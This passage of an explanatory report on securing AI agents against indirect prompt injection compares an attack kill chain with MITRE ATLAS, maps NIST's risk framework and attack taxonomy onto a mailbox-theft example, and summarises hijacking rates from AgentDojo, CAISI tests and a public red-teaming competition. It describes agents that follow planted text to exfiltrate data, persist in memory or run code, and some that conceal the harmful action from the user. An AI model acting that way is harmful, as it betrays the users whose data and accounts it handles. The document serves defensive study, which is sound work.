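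| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | Command and Control |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | Lateral Movement |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or does other damage | Collection, Exfiltration and Impact |

The main difference is that Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection as the attacker's way in, while MITRE classifies it as Execution. In their kill chain, the stage is complete once the text is in the context window. MITRE separates the text's arrival from the model following it, which is more useful for investigating a failed attack. If the manager's assistant had read the price list and ignored the hidden text, an investigator using ATLAS could record initial access without execution, while one using the kill chain would record a completed prompt injection.

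In ATLAS, reconnaissance happens before an attack, when someone studies a target from outside. The kill chain also moves this stage to after entry, when the planted text gets the model to report which files and tools it can reach. An attacker can therefore plant text on a public web page without knowing which agents will read it. Many attacks skip this stage because the attacker has prepared for one particular product.

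The kill chain describes persistence more clearly by dividing it into two kinds. With retrieval-dependent persistence, planted text stays in a mailbox or document store and takes effect only when a search finds it. With retrieval-independent persistence, the text is in the agent's memory and enters every later session. The price list in the manager's mailbox has the weaker, retrieval-dependent kind because a search has to select it. HiddenLayer's attack has the retrieval-independent kind because its instructions became part of every later system prompt.

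Command and control depends on persistence and on an application that fetches text from the internet. Among their 36 cases, Brodt and colleagues found only two attacks that achieved it through prompts alone, one against ChatGPT in October 2024 and one against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. In others, the attacker used the agent to run a program and then relied on conventional malicious software. HiddenLayer's attack, which appeared just after their review ended, falls between these types because it ran a script to establish itself but used the agent's prompts to carry later commands.

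Attacks in their sample grew longer over time. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from January 2025 to January 2026. Those figures add up to 22, but their abstract gives the total as 21. No attack passed through more than five stages. Morris II, a 2024 demonstration, was among those that reached five. Its planted text made email assistants copy it into outgoing messages, which spread it to other people's assistants.

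Part of the increase may come from how the paper counts stages. It credits GeminiJack with persistence because the planted document remains available to later searches. It also credits the attack with privilege escalation, which it defines as bypassing a safety limit, although the entry describes only automatic retrieval. Counted this way, a fairly simple theft has four stages. The paper also covers prominent cases, and researchers may get more attention for longer attacks. The trend is still believable because products gained memory and more tools over the same period.

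Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises the defensive advice as telling defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to break the chain afterwards. Brodt and colleagues assess each defence by the stage it affects, the burden it places on users, and the work needed to install and maintain it. ATLAS mitigations are easier to look up by technique, but the OpenClaw table covers neither the burden on users nor the work required. The kill chain would be more useful to a developer deciding where to spend a limited budget.

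In one defence that Brodt and colleagues assess, the agent writes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads any outside material. Planted text then cannot add a new tool call, though it can still change the values in a planned one. This would stop the assistant from searching for bank details during a morning summary, but not from sending a signed quote to the wrong address. They also note that attackers have got around such plans with instructions that wait for a later request. Running the agent's actions in an isolated environment gives firmer protection, but they rate it as costly to install and restrictive for users.

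### Who supplies the evidence

ATT&CK has a much larger record of real attackers than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 182 groups and 61 campaigns in ATT&CK. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, some of which are exercises. Demonstrations are often the only public evidence of attacks on agents, so excluding them would leave defenders without warning of attacks that researchers have shown to work. But the number of agent techniques in ATLAS reflects how much people have studied agents at least as much as how often criminals attack them.

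Part of the catalogue also comes from security companies' own research. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, writes that the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques were based on its research and other published work. MITRE's notes for version 5.0.0 list 15 new entries without identifying which came from Zenity. HiddenLayer supplied the research for a case study about the kind of risk it sells protection against.

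These companies have reason to present the threat as broad and new, and to study the products and weaknesses their own tools address. But the attacks worked on real products, and vendors such as Microsoft and OpenAI have confirmed and fixed comparable flaws. The bias is more likely to affect which techniques MITRE lists, and how finely it divides them, than to lead it to list techniques that don't work.

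A broader group of contributors partly offsets this. The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank include the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet. They also include five banks, a hospital group and the engineering company Siemens, all of which mainly need to protect their own systems. MITRE's project with the 16 organisations has also begun to write code that reproduces attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and MITRE plans to publish it. A company could then test a technique on its own system instead of relying on a vendor's demonstration.

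## NIST: risk management functions, the generative AI profile and the attack taxonomy

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) describes how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI systems. Unlike OWASP's lists and ATLAS, it doesn't catalogue attacks, so it has no entry for hidden text in an email. NIST names that attack in two companion documents, its 2024 generative AI profile and its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

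### What the four functions ask of a firm

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides an organisation's risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers what a system does and what could go wrong, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the decisions that follow. Each function has numbered subcategories that specify outcomes, and the organisation chooses how to achieve them.

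The building firm could apply the framework to the manager's assistant. The table paraphrases the subcategories that bear most directly on a zero-click attack.

| Subcategory | Result to reach | In the building firm |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | The amount of risk management fits the organisation's risk tolerance | The owner decides how much risk of a leak is acceptable |
| Govern 1.6 | The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems | The list includes assistants that employees connected themselves |
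| Map 4.2 | The organisation has identified the controls on each component, including third-party ones | Someone records what the mail connector can do and what limits it |
| Map 5.1 | The organisation has estimated the likelihood and size of each impact | The estimate covers theft through planted text |
| Measure 2.4 | The organisation monitors the system in use | Someone reviews which tools the assistant calls and where it sends mail |
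| Measure 2.7 | The organisation has evaluated and documented security and resilience | A tester plants harmless instructions in emails and records how often the assistant follows them |
| Manage 1.3 | The organisation has planned a response to each high-priority risk | The firm removes the sending tool, restricts it or accepts the risk |
| Manage 2.4 | Someone can override or switch off a system that misbehaves | The manager knows how to disconnect the assistant |

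The rest of the process depends on the inventory in Govern 1.6. If the manager connected the assistant to her mailbox without telling anyone, the owner won't know there is anything to map or test.

Mapping gives the firm its best chance of noticing the danger before an attack. A firm that writes down what the assistant reads, which private data it can reach and where it can send messages has listed Willison's three conditions for data theft. But the framework does not mention those conditions, so a firm that has never heard of prompt injection might record "reads email" as a feature without seeing the risk.

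Measure 2.7, the subcategory closest to prompt injection, covers evaluating and documenting security, but it doesn't specify which attacks to test, how many attempts to make or what counts as a pass. A firm could satisfy it by sending its assistant ten crude test emails, seeing it ignore them all and filing a report. Another firm could satisfy it by paying testers to spend a month adapting their attacks to the product, and would learn much more. Measure 1.1 helps a little because it covers documenting risks that an organisation cannot measure. Under it, the first firm could at least record that its ten emails were a poor test of how the assistant would handle a determined attacker.

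Under Manage 1.3, an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. The firm could mitigate this one by holding messages to unfamiliar addresses, or avoid it by removing the sending tool. It could also transfer the risk by buying insurance, or accept it for the sake of convenience. Neither insurance nor acceptance makes the assistant harder to exploit. The off switch in Manage 2.4 is of limited use against this attack, because the theft takes one email and the manager would have no reason to use the switch until afterwards.

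### Prompt injection in the Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, has the same main title as the framework it supplements. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, suggests actions under the framework's subcategories, and tags each action with the risks it addresses.

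The Profile places prompt injection under its ninth risk, Information Security, along with the use of AI to help hackers. It defines prompt injection as changing a system's input to make it behave in unintended ways, and separates direct from indirect injection. In indirect injection, attackers work remotely and "exploit LLM-integrated applications by injecting prompts into data likely to be retrieved". NIST adds that researchers had already used this method to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on someone else's machine. The Profile therefore described the essentials of a zero-click attack, without using the term, almost a year before Aim published EchoLeak.

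The summary of the 12 risks at the front of the Profile is less helpful. Its Information Security entry covers attacks on a system's availability and on the confidentiality or integrity of "training data, code, or model weights". The manager's bank details don't fit that list, so a reader who used only the summary might classify the theft as Data Privacy alone, which covers leaks of personal and other sensitive data. The fuller description supports both labels, with Information Security for the method and Data Privacy for the loss. Value Chain and Component Integration also applies if the firm never vetted its mail connector. Human-AI Configuration, which includes excessive reliance on automated systems, fits a user who approves whatever the assistant proposes.

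Several of the suggested actions would help the firm:

- Evaluate the robustness of safety measures before deployment and afterwards, with both internal and external evaluations (GV-1.2-002).
- When assigning a system to a risk tier, consider its dependencies on other IT and data systems, the possibility of malicious use, and whether it introduces significant new security vulnerabilities (GV-1.3-001).
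- Set minimum thresholds that a system must meet before anyone approves its deployment (GV-1.3-002).
- Prepare a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007).
- Review how the organisation handled each incident, and update its procedures where the review finds gaps (GV-1.5-002).
- Attack the system deliberately to test its resistance to, among other things, prompt injection, which the Profile recommends under Measure 2.7.

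The deployment threshold is potentially the strongest of these, because the firm could include a condition about tool calls. For example, it could refuse to deploy any assistant that can email an address the firm has never used. The Profile lets the organisation decide what the threshold contains.

NIST tagged neither the risk-tier action nor the threshold action with Information Security, even though the risk-tier action explicitly mentions security vulnerabilities. A security team that read only the actions with that tag would miss both.

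None of these six actions covers what an assistant may send or to whom, largely because of the Profile's scope. NIST states that the suggested actions mainly address governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, which the public working group behind the Profile concentrated on. The Profile also covers only some of the framework's subcategories, with more to come in later revisions.

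### Indirect prompt injection in the attack taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers the attack in more detail. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attack on the manager targets a deployed generative system. The attacker wants private data, controls one email and knows almost nothing about the model.

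The taxonomy separates direct from indirect attacks by the capability the attacker needs. A direct prompting attack comes from the system's primary user and needs query access, the ability to send prompts to the model. Indirect prompt injection needs resource control, the ability to change a document, web page or other material the model takes in while running. In the price list example, the attacker has resource control over one item in the manager's mailbox.

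Like Intrinsec's label, this division fits AI Recommendation Poisoning poorly, because the visitor who submits the company's prompt is the primary user but not the attacker.

**Goal.** Indirect prompt injection has the identifier NISTAML.015 and can serve three of the taxonomy's four goals for attacks on generative AI.

| Attacker's goal | What planted text might do to the manager's assistant | More specific identifier |
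|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Set it a slow, pointless task before every answer, or tell it that it may not search | NISTAML.016; NISTAML.017 for slow tasks |
| Integrity violation | Make it write a false summary or carry out the attacker's task | NISTAML.027 |
| Privacy compromise | Make it forward private mail, or coax information out of the manager and pass it on | NISTAML.039; NISTAML.036 |

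The fourth goal is misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets around the system owner's restrictions, for instance to obtain dangerous instructions. The taxonomy's index lists only direct attacks under this goal.

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate NISTAML.039, Compromising Connected Resources, with a model in an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. This is almost exactly the attack on the manager. The attack is also an integrity violation, because that category includes hijacking an agent to perform an attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. One theft can therefore require an attacker to pursue two goals, a combination the taxonomy allows.

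EchoLeak is harder to classify because it fits two identifiers. The taxonomy lists leaks through images under NISTAML.036, Leaking Information from User Interactions, but the mail and files that EchoLeak exposed were connected resources, which belong under NISTAML.039. NISTAML.036 covers both a model that opens the attacker's address itself and one that suggests the address for the user to visit. The taxonomy has no property for what the victim does, so EchoLeak's one-click and zero-click versions would receive the same labels.

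The taxonomy classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole machine learning system including its weights, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows very little. This distinction matters for attacks whose text is optimized against a known model, but it is less useful for defending an agent. The man who sent the price list would gain little from the model's weights and more from knowing which tools the assistant has and what the manager usually asks. Radware's attack on ChatGPT depended on this kind of knowledge, which a security team should record separately.

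The taxonomy also lists techniques that make planted text more effective. Attackers can split the text so that one item sends the model to another for further instructions. Researchers have shown that a single poisoned document in a collection can influence a model's answers in several ways, and that some optimised text still works after a retrieval system has divided and filtered the documents. A test under Measure 2.7 that puts one plain instruction in one email would not cover any of these techniques.

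### Agents and terminology in the taxonomy

The taxonomy gives agents a short section but no identifier. Vassilev's slides on the 2025 edition list agents among the additions, along with supply chain attacks and the index. The taxonomy treats an agent as a system in which existing attacks can do more harm, because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. Tool misuse has no entry, so an assessor has to record it by its result, as an integrity violation or a privacy compromise, and describe the tool's role in words. Vassilev and colleagues described research on agent security as still in its early stages, which was a fair judgement in March 2025, three months before EchoLeak became public.

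The index is meant to let companies refer precisely to attacks and build products that check compliance. Since June 2025, NIST's record for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on one of the index's pages, which NIST may correct in a future revision. The index also omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, although both appear in the body of the document. Because of these problems, it is safer for a team to record an attack's name alongside its identifier.

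NIST's two documents define prompt injection differently. The Profile's definition covers any altered input that produces unintended behaviour, which is close to OWASP's broad definition. The taxonomy defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. This definition excludes accidents and is much closer to Willison's. The taxonomy still follows common usage in calling jailbreaking a technique for indirect injection, although its glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack.

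Vassilev and colleagues conclude, much as David C does, that developers should assume injection is possible when they design systems. A developer might use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore cannot guarantee that no prompt will trigger it. Finding such a prompt may still be difficult, and they recommend testing because it can make an attack require more effort than many attackers will put in. In practice, the effort required has not yet been enough to keep attackers out, since participants in a competition that CAISI helped to analyse hijacked every targeted model at least once.

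AI 100-2 deliberately leaves organisations to decide whether to use an AI system despite these attacks, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use. The building firm can learn the attack's name and the limits of the defences from the taxonomy, but it has to use the framework's Govern and Manage functions to decide whether the assistant should keep its sending tool.

### NIST's work on agents in 2026

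NIST began several projects on agents in 2026, and most had not produced finished guidance by late October.

| Project | State in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information on securing agents | Closed on 9 March; responses feed into future voluntary guidelines |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | A programme of work, launched on 17 February |
| SP 800-53 control overlays for agents | Planned; no draft on the project's page |
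| Incident practices for training and evaluation | Released on 16 October; voluntary |
| Design tenets for agent identity | Released as a blog post on 27 October; practice guide to follow |

Anyone searching for these documents needs two sets of terms. An executive order of 29 September directed federal departments to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST has renamed current projects but left older publications unchanged. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

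In January, CAISI issued a request for information asking companies, academics and security researchers how to develop and deploy agents securely. The request collects evidence and gives no guidance. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* names indirect prompt injection as an example of the risk from hostile data, which it distinguishes from the risk of a compromised model and the risk that a model harms security without any attacker. The questions also covered ways to constrain and monitor an agent's access where it runs, which is the control the manager's assistant lacks. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* quotes the request's warning that agents "may be susceptible to hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits".

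NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three kinds of work: helping industry develop standards and helping the US lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and researching agent security and identity. The initiative aims to widen adoption as much as to improve security. CAISI planned meetings from April on barriers to AI use in particular sectors, and in May GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported on a CAISI project to reduce barriers to agents in fields including healthcare. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early because the resulting standards may influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

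NIST's proposed control overlays would come closest to specifying what a firm's software should enforce. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project in August 2025 and described it as a complement to the AI RMF. The proposed overlays cover five uses of AI, including single agents and systems of several agents.

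NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion draft from January, is an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that classifies or forecasts. It lists five planned volumes, the last of which, NISTIR 8605D, covers agents. NIST intended to release public drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the January outline after an update on 20 October, so the schedule seems to have slipped.

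**Agent identity.** The design tenets are the finished text most relevant to a mailbox agent. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they treat each agent as having its own identity, distinct from that of the person it works for. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. If the manager's firm followed this principle, the model could still propose an email to the attacker, but a fixed rule outside the model would determine whether it was sent.

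The blog post states that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and recommends combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy and predictable access decisions to counter confused-deputy attacks. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not satisfy every tenet, and a practice guide with working examples is still to come.

NIST wrote its incident practices with the National Security Agency and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an instruction can come from an attacker as well as the operator. An action that results from prompt injection therefore counts as instructed and is not the primary cause of a control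 incident.

The theft from the manager's mailbox falls outside that definition of a control incident and is better described as a conventional cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The distinction makes sense for investigators who want to know whether a model departed from its task on its own. But a firm that searched only the new document for help with hijacked agents could wrongly conclude that NIST had left them out of incident response.

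The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga makes a related complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He points out that the incident practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but omit the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, and the practices were written chiefly for laboratories. Even so, access records would be among the best evidence in a mailbox theft, because the agent does not write them. The identity tenets, released 11 days after the incident practices, cover part of this gap.

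None of these projects revises the AI RMF or provides a profile of it for agents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but that would not affect its treatment of tool calls. Outside groups also publish "agentic profiles" based on the framework. These may be useful, but they are not NIST guidance, and a supplier who cites one should name its publisher.

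### Can a firm follow the framework and leave tool calls unchecked?

A firm could do everything in the AI RMF and still have an assistant that emails bank details to strangers. Suppose the building firm adopts a policy, lists the assistant in its inventory and maps its connections. A tester sends 200 emails with planted instructions, and the assistant follows the instructions in three. The owner considers 1.5% a small risk, accepts it and records the decision. The firm has governed, mapped, measured and managed the risk, but no software checks where the assistant sends mail. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

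Defenders of the framework can reply that it was never meant to supply such a check. It is voluntary, and it has to serve a hospital that reads scans and a bank that scores loans as well as a firm with a mail assistant. A rule about email recipients would be useless to most of them. NIST leaves the details to profiles and controls, which it can update without changing the framework. The owner could also have reached the right answer by using the framework. Better mapping would have shown him that attackers can repeat the attempt with little effort, and Manage 1.3 allowed him to remove the sending tool.

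This is a good defence of the framework's design, but it depends on companion documents that NIST has not finished. The Generative AI Profile names prompt injection and recommends testing for it, but doesn't set limits on tools. The overlays for agents are due in 2027 at the earliest. For now, a firm that relies on NIST's AI guidance alone has to work out run-time controls itself.

A firm securing an AI assistant can start with some existing SP 800-53 controls. Least privilege (AC-6) covers programs that act on a user's behalf, so it can justify removing functions the assistant does not need. It is weaker against an attacker who misuses the access that remains. Information flow enforcement (AC-4) addresses that problem more directly because it concerns where data may travel. The firm could base a rule on it that blocks messages to unapproved addresses, regardless of who or what prompted them.

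The criticism therefore applies more to how people may use the framework than to the framework itself. If Pillsbury is right that voluntary standards will influence procurement, more suppliers will tell customers that they follow NIST. That statement describes how a supplier manages risk but gives little information about what its agent can do. A customer should also ask which tool calls the software blocks without relying on the model, and how many attacks the supplier tried against the agent.

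## How often agents are hijacked in tests

Testers measure hijacking by planting instructions in simulated data and counting how often an agent carries them out. The rates vary widely, even for one model. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed fewer than 4% of planted instructions in one of the company's tests, but followed them in 52% of runs in another. Each figure depends on the attacks, the agent's task and what the testers counted as an attempt.

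### How AgentDojo stages an attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment that gives an agent simulated accounts full of invented data. It has four settings: an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank.

Each test case pairs a legitimate request (the user task), such as counting the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal (the injection task), such as sending a security code to an outside address. The software places the attacker's text where a stranger could realistically have put it and where the agent will read it during the user's task. The agent chooses its own tool calls, as it would in a real mailbox.

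Conventional code compares the simulated accounts before and after the run to see whether the agent sent the attacker's email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

The test produces three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
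- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

Tests need to score usefulness separately from security because an agent that refused every request would be perfectly secure but useless. The theft from the office manager's mailbox would count as a successful attack even though she received a good summary.

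Published descriptions of AgentDojo give different sizes for it. The version in the original paper has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting produces its 629 test cases.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
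| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Later versions of AgentDojo have more test cases. The documentation for the version in Inspect Evals, a UK government testing library, lists 14 injection tasks for the workspace setting, which raises that setting alone to 560 cases. This explains why *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of over 900.

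In the original tests, the strongest single attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The rate reached 92% in the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. It was zero for a travel task that required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two, which counted as a failed attack even though either action could harm the user.

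Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised the attack's success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, while using a wrong name roughly halved it. An attacker who is unsure of a name would therefore do better to leave it out than to guess.

The software that runs the test also affects the result. Inspect Evals lists a 47.69% attack success rate for GPT-4o from AgentDojo's leaderboard, but measured 31.4% in its own version of the test with the same model and type of attack. A difference of that size between two suppliers' figures may therefore come entirely from the test software, not their models.

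### NIST's tests of January 2025

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of agents running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model was among the best at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it 11% of the time.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace's user tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks could not succeed just by fitting the tasks they were developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests an attacker needs to know little about a victim's software.

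The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% measured how well it resisted attacks that were already public when Anthropic released it, so a customer who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated a determined attacker.

CAISI also added tasks for three kinds of harm that AgentDojo had not covered: remote code execution, automated phishing of people the user is due to meet, and database exfiltration, which means sending out data in bulk, such as all the user's cloud files. For remote code execution, CAISI gave the agent a command line on an isolated Linux system that stood in for the user's computer. The agent frequently followed the planted instructions for all three kinds of harm. According to US AISI's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the record for the institute's version of the software, staff also fixed errors in the original tasks and removed some poor-quality ones. AgentDojo's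 maintainers later adopted most of the fixes and the bulk exfiltration tasks.

CAISI measured five injection tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and very damaging, while the large data theft succeeded less often but would do the victim far more harm than a stray email. A firm testing its own assistant under NIST's Measure function would learn more from the rate for each kind of harm than from one combined score.

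### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within eight attempts. Reaching an even chance takes about 140 attempts at 0.5% and about 350 at 0.2%, so lower rates give defenders more time.

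Real attempts are not independent, and measured results are usually lower than the formula predicts. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives them for Claude Opus 5. The table compares these results with what the formula predicts from a single attempt.

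| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is probably that a single rate averages easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack never works in half of all situations and works 10% of the time in the other half. Its average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The true chance is about 50%, because repeating the attack doesn't help in situations where it never works.

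Outside a test, one attempt can also affect the next. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can rewrite the text, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Their chances fall if a defender notices an attempt and blocks the sender. The manager's firm can reasonably treat the formula as a warning against dismissing a small rate, but not as a forecast.

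### The public competition

CAISI's 2025 attacks came from a small group of specialists, but a later competition run by the security company Gray Swan was open to the public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2%). CAISI points out that participants hijacked every model at least once.

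The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as email in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in eight. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails and a planted message tells the agent to mark a contract deadline as read. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of it. That second condition suits zero-click attacks because the victim sees only an ordinary summary.

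Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. General ability did not explain the difference. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on a demanding science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

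Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and listed them in random order, so participants are unlikely to have favoured particular models in their attacks. A company's training could still, by chance, have resembled the scenarios its staff had helped to shape.

**Transfer between models.** After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against the most resistant model available and expect it to work on many others. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models,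 so a company that switches suppliers after an attack may still be vulnerable.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within one turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. The man who sent the price list couldn't see the manager's request or her earlier messages. The organisers also asked suppliers to switch off any separate filters, so the rates may leave out the protection those filters provide.

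Calling these rates an "upper bound" is too strong, for two reasons. First, they include every failed draft, and a finished attack works far more often than a draft. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked on, at least half worked again. Second, the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user, although telling users that their bank details have already been stolen does little to help them. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate, and hid it in about half of those.

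**DeepSeek and US models.** In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models. Testers could more easily get them to send phishing emails, run malicious software and give away login details. The competition results partly support this finding. Participants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario the organisers tried it on, but the most vulnerable of the 13 models was American. A model's own test results are therefore a better guide for buyers than its country of origin.

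### Newer models

The newest comparable results come from attacks that Gray Swan collected in its competitions and replayed against later models. Two companies have published the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security quotes the results for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September.

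| Model | Results published with Opus 5 | Results published with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

The two columns are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both and did worse in OpenAI's, which used 1,810 attacks from the first two competitions of 2026. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had its safeguards switched on. As a rough guide, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, and about three times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra. This suggests that Opus 5 was a harder target than Astra, but only testing both models on the same attacks could confirm it.

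OpenAI's other tests found larger differences between the same two models. In its internal test of indirect injection, which uses an automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, Sol. In another test, agents on a browsing task came across a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't indicate how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use. But Sol's two results show that a model can do well against one kind of planted text and badly against another.

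How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but attackers often succeeded when the same model operated a computer through its screen. Another VentureBeat article reports that 7.03% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding test. A stronger attacker and a weaker model are equally plausible explanations for that rise.

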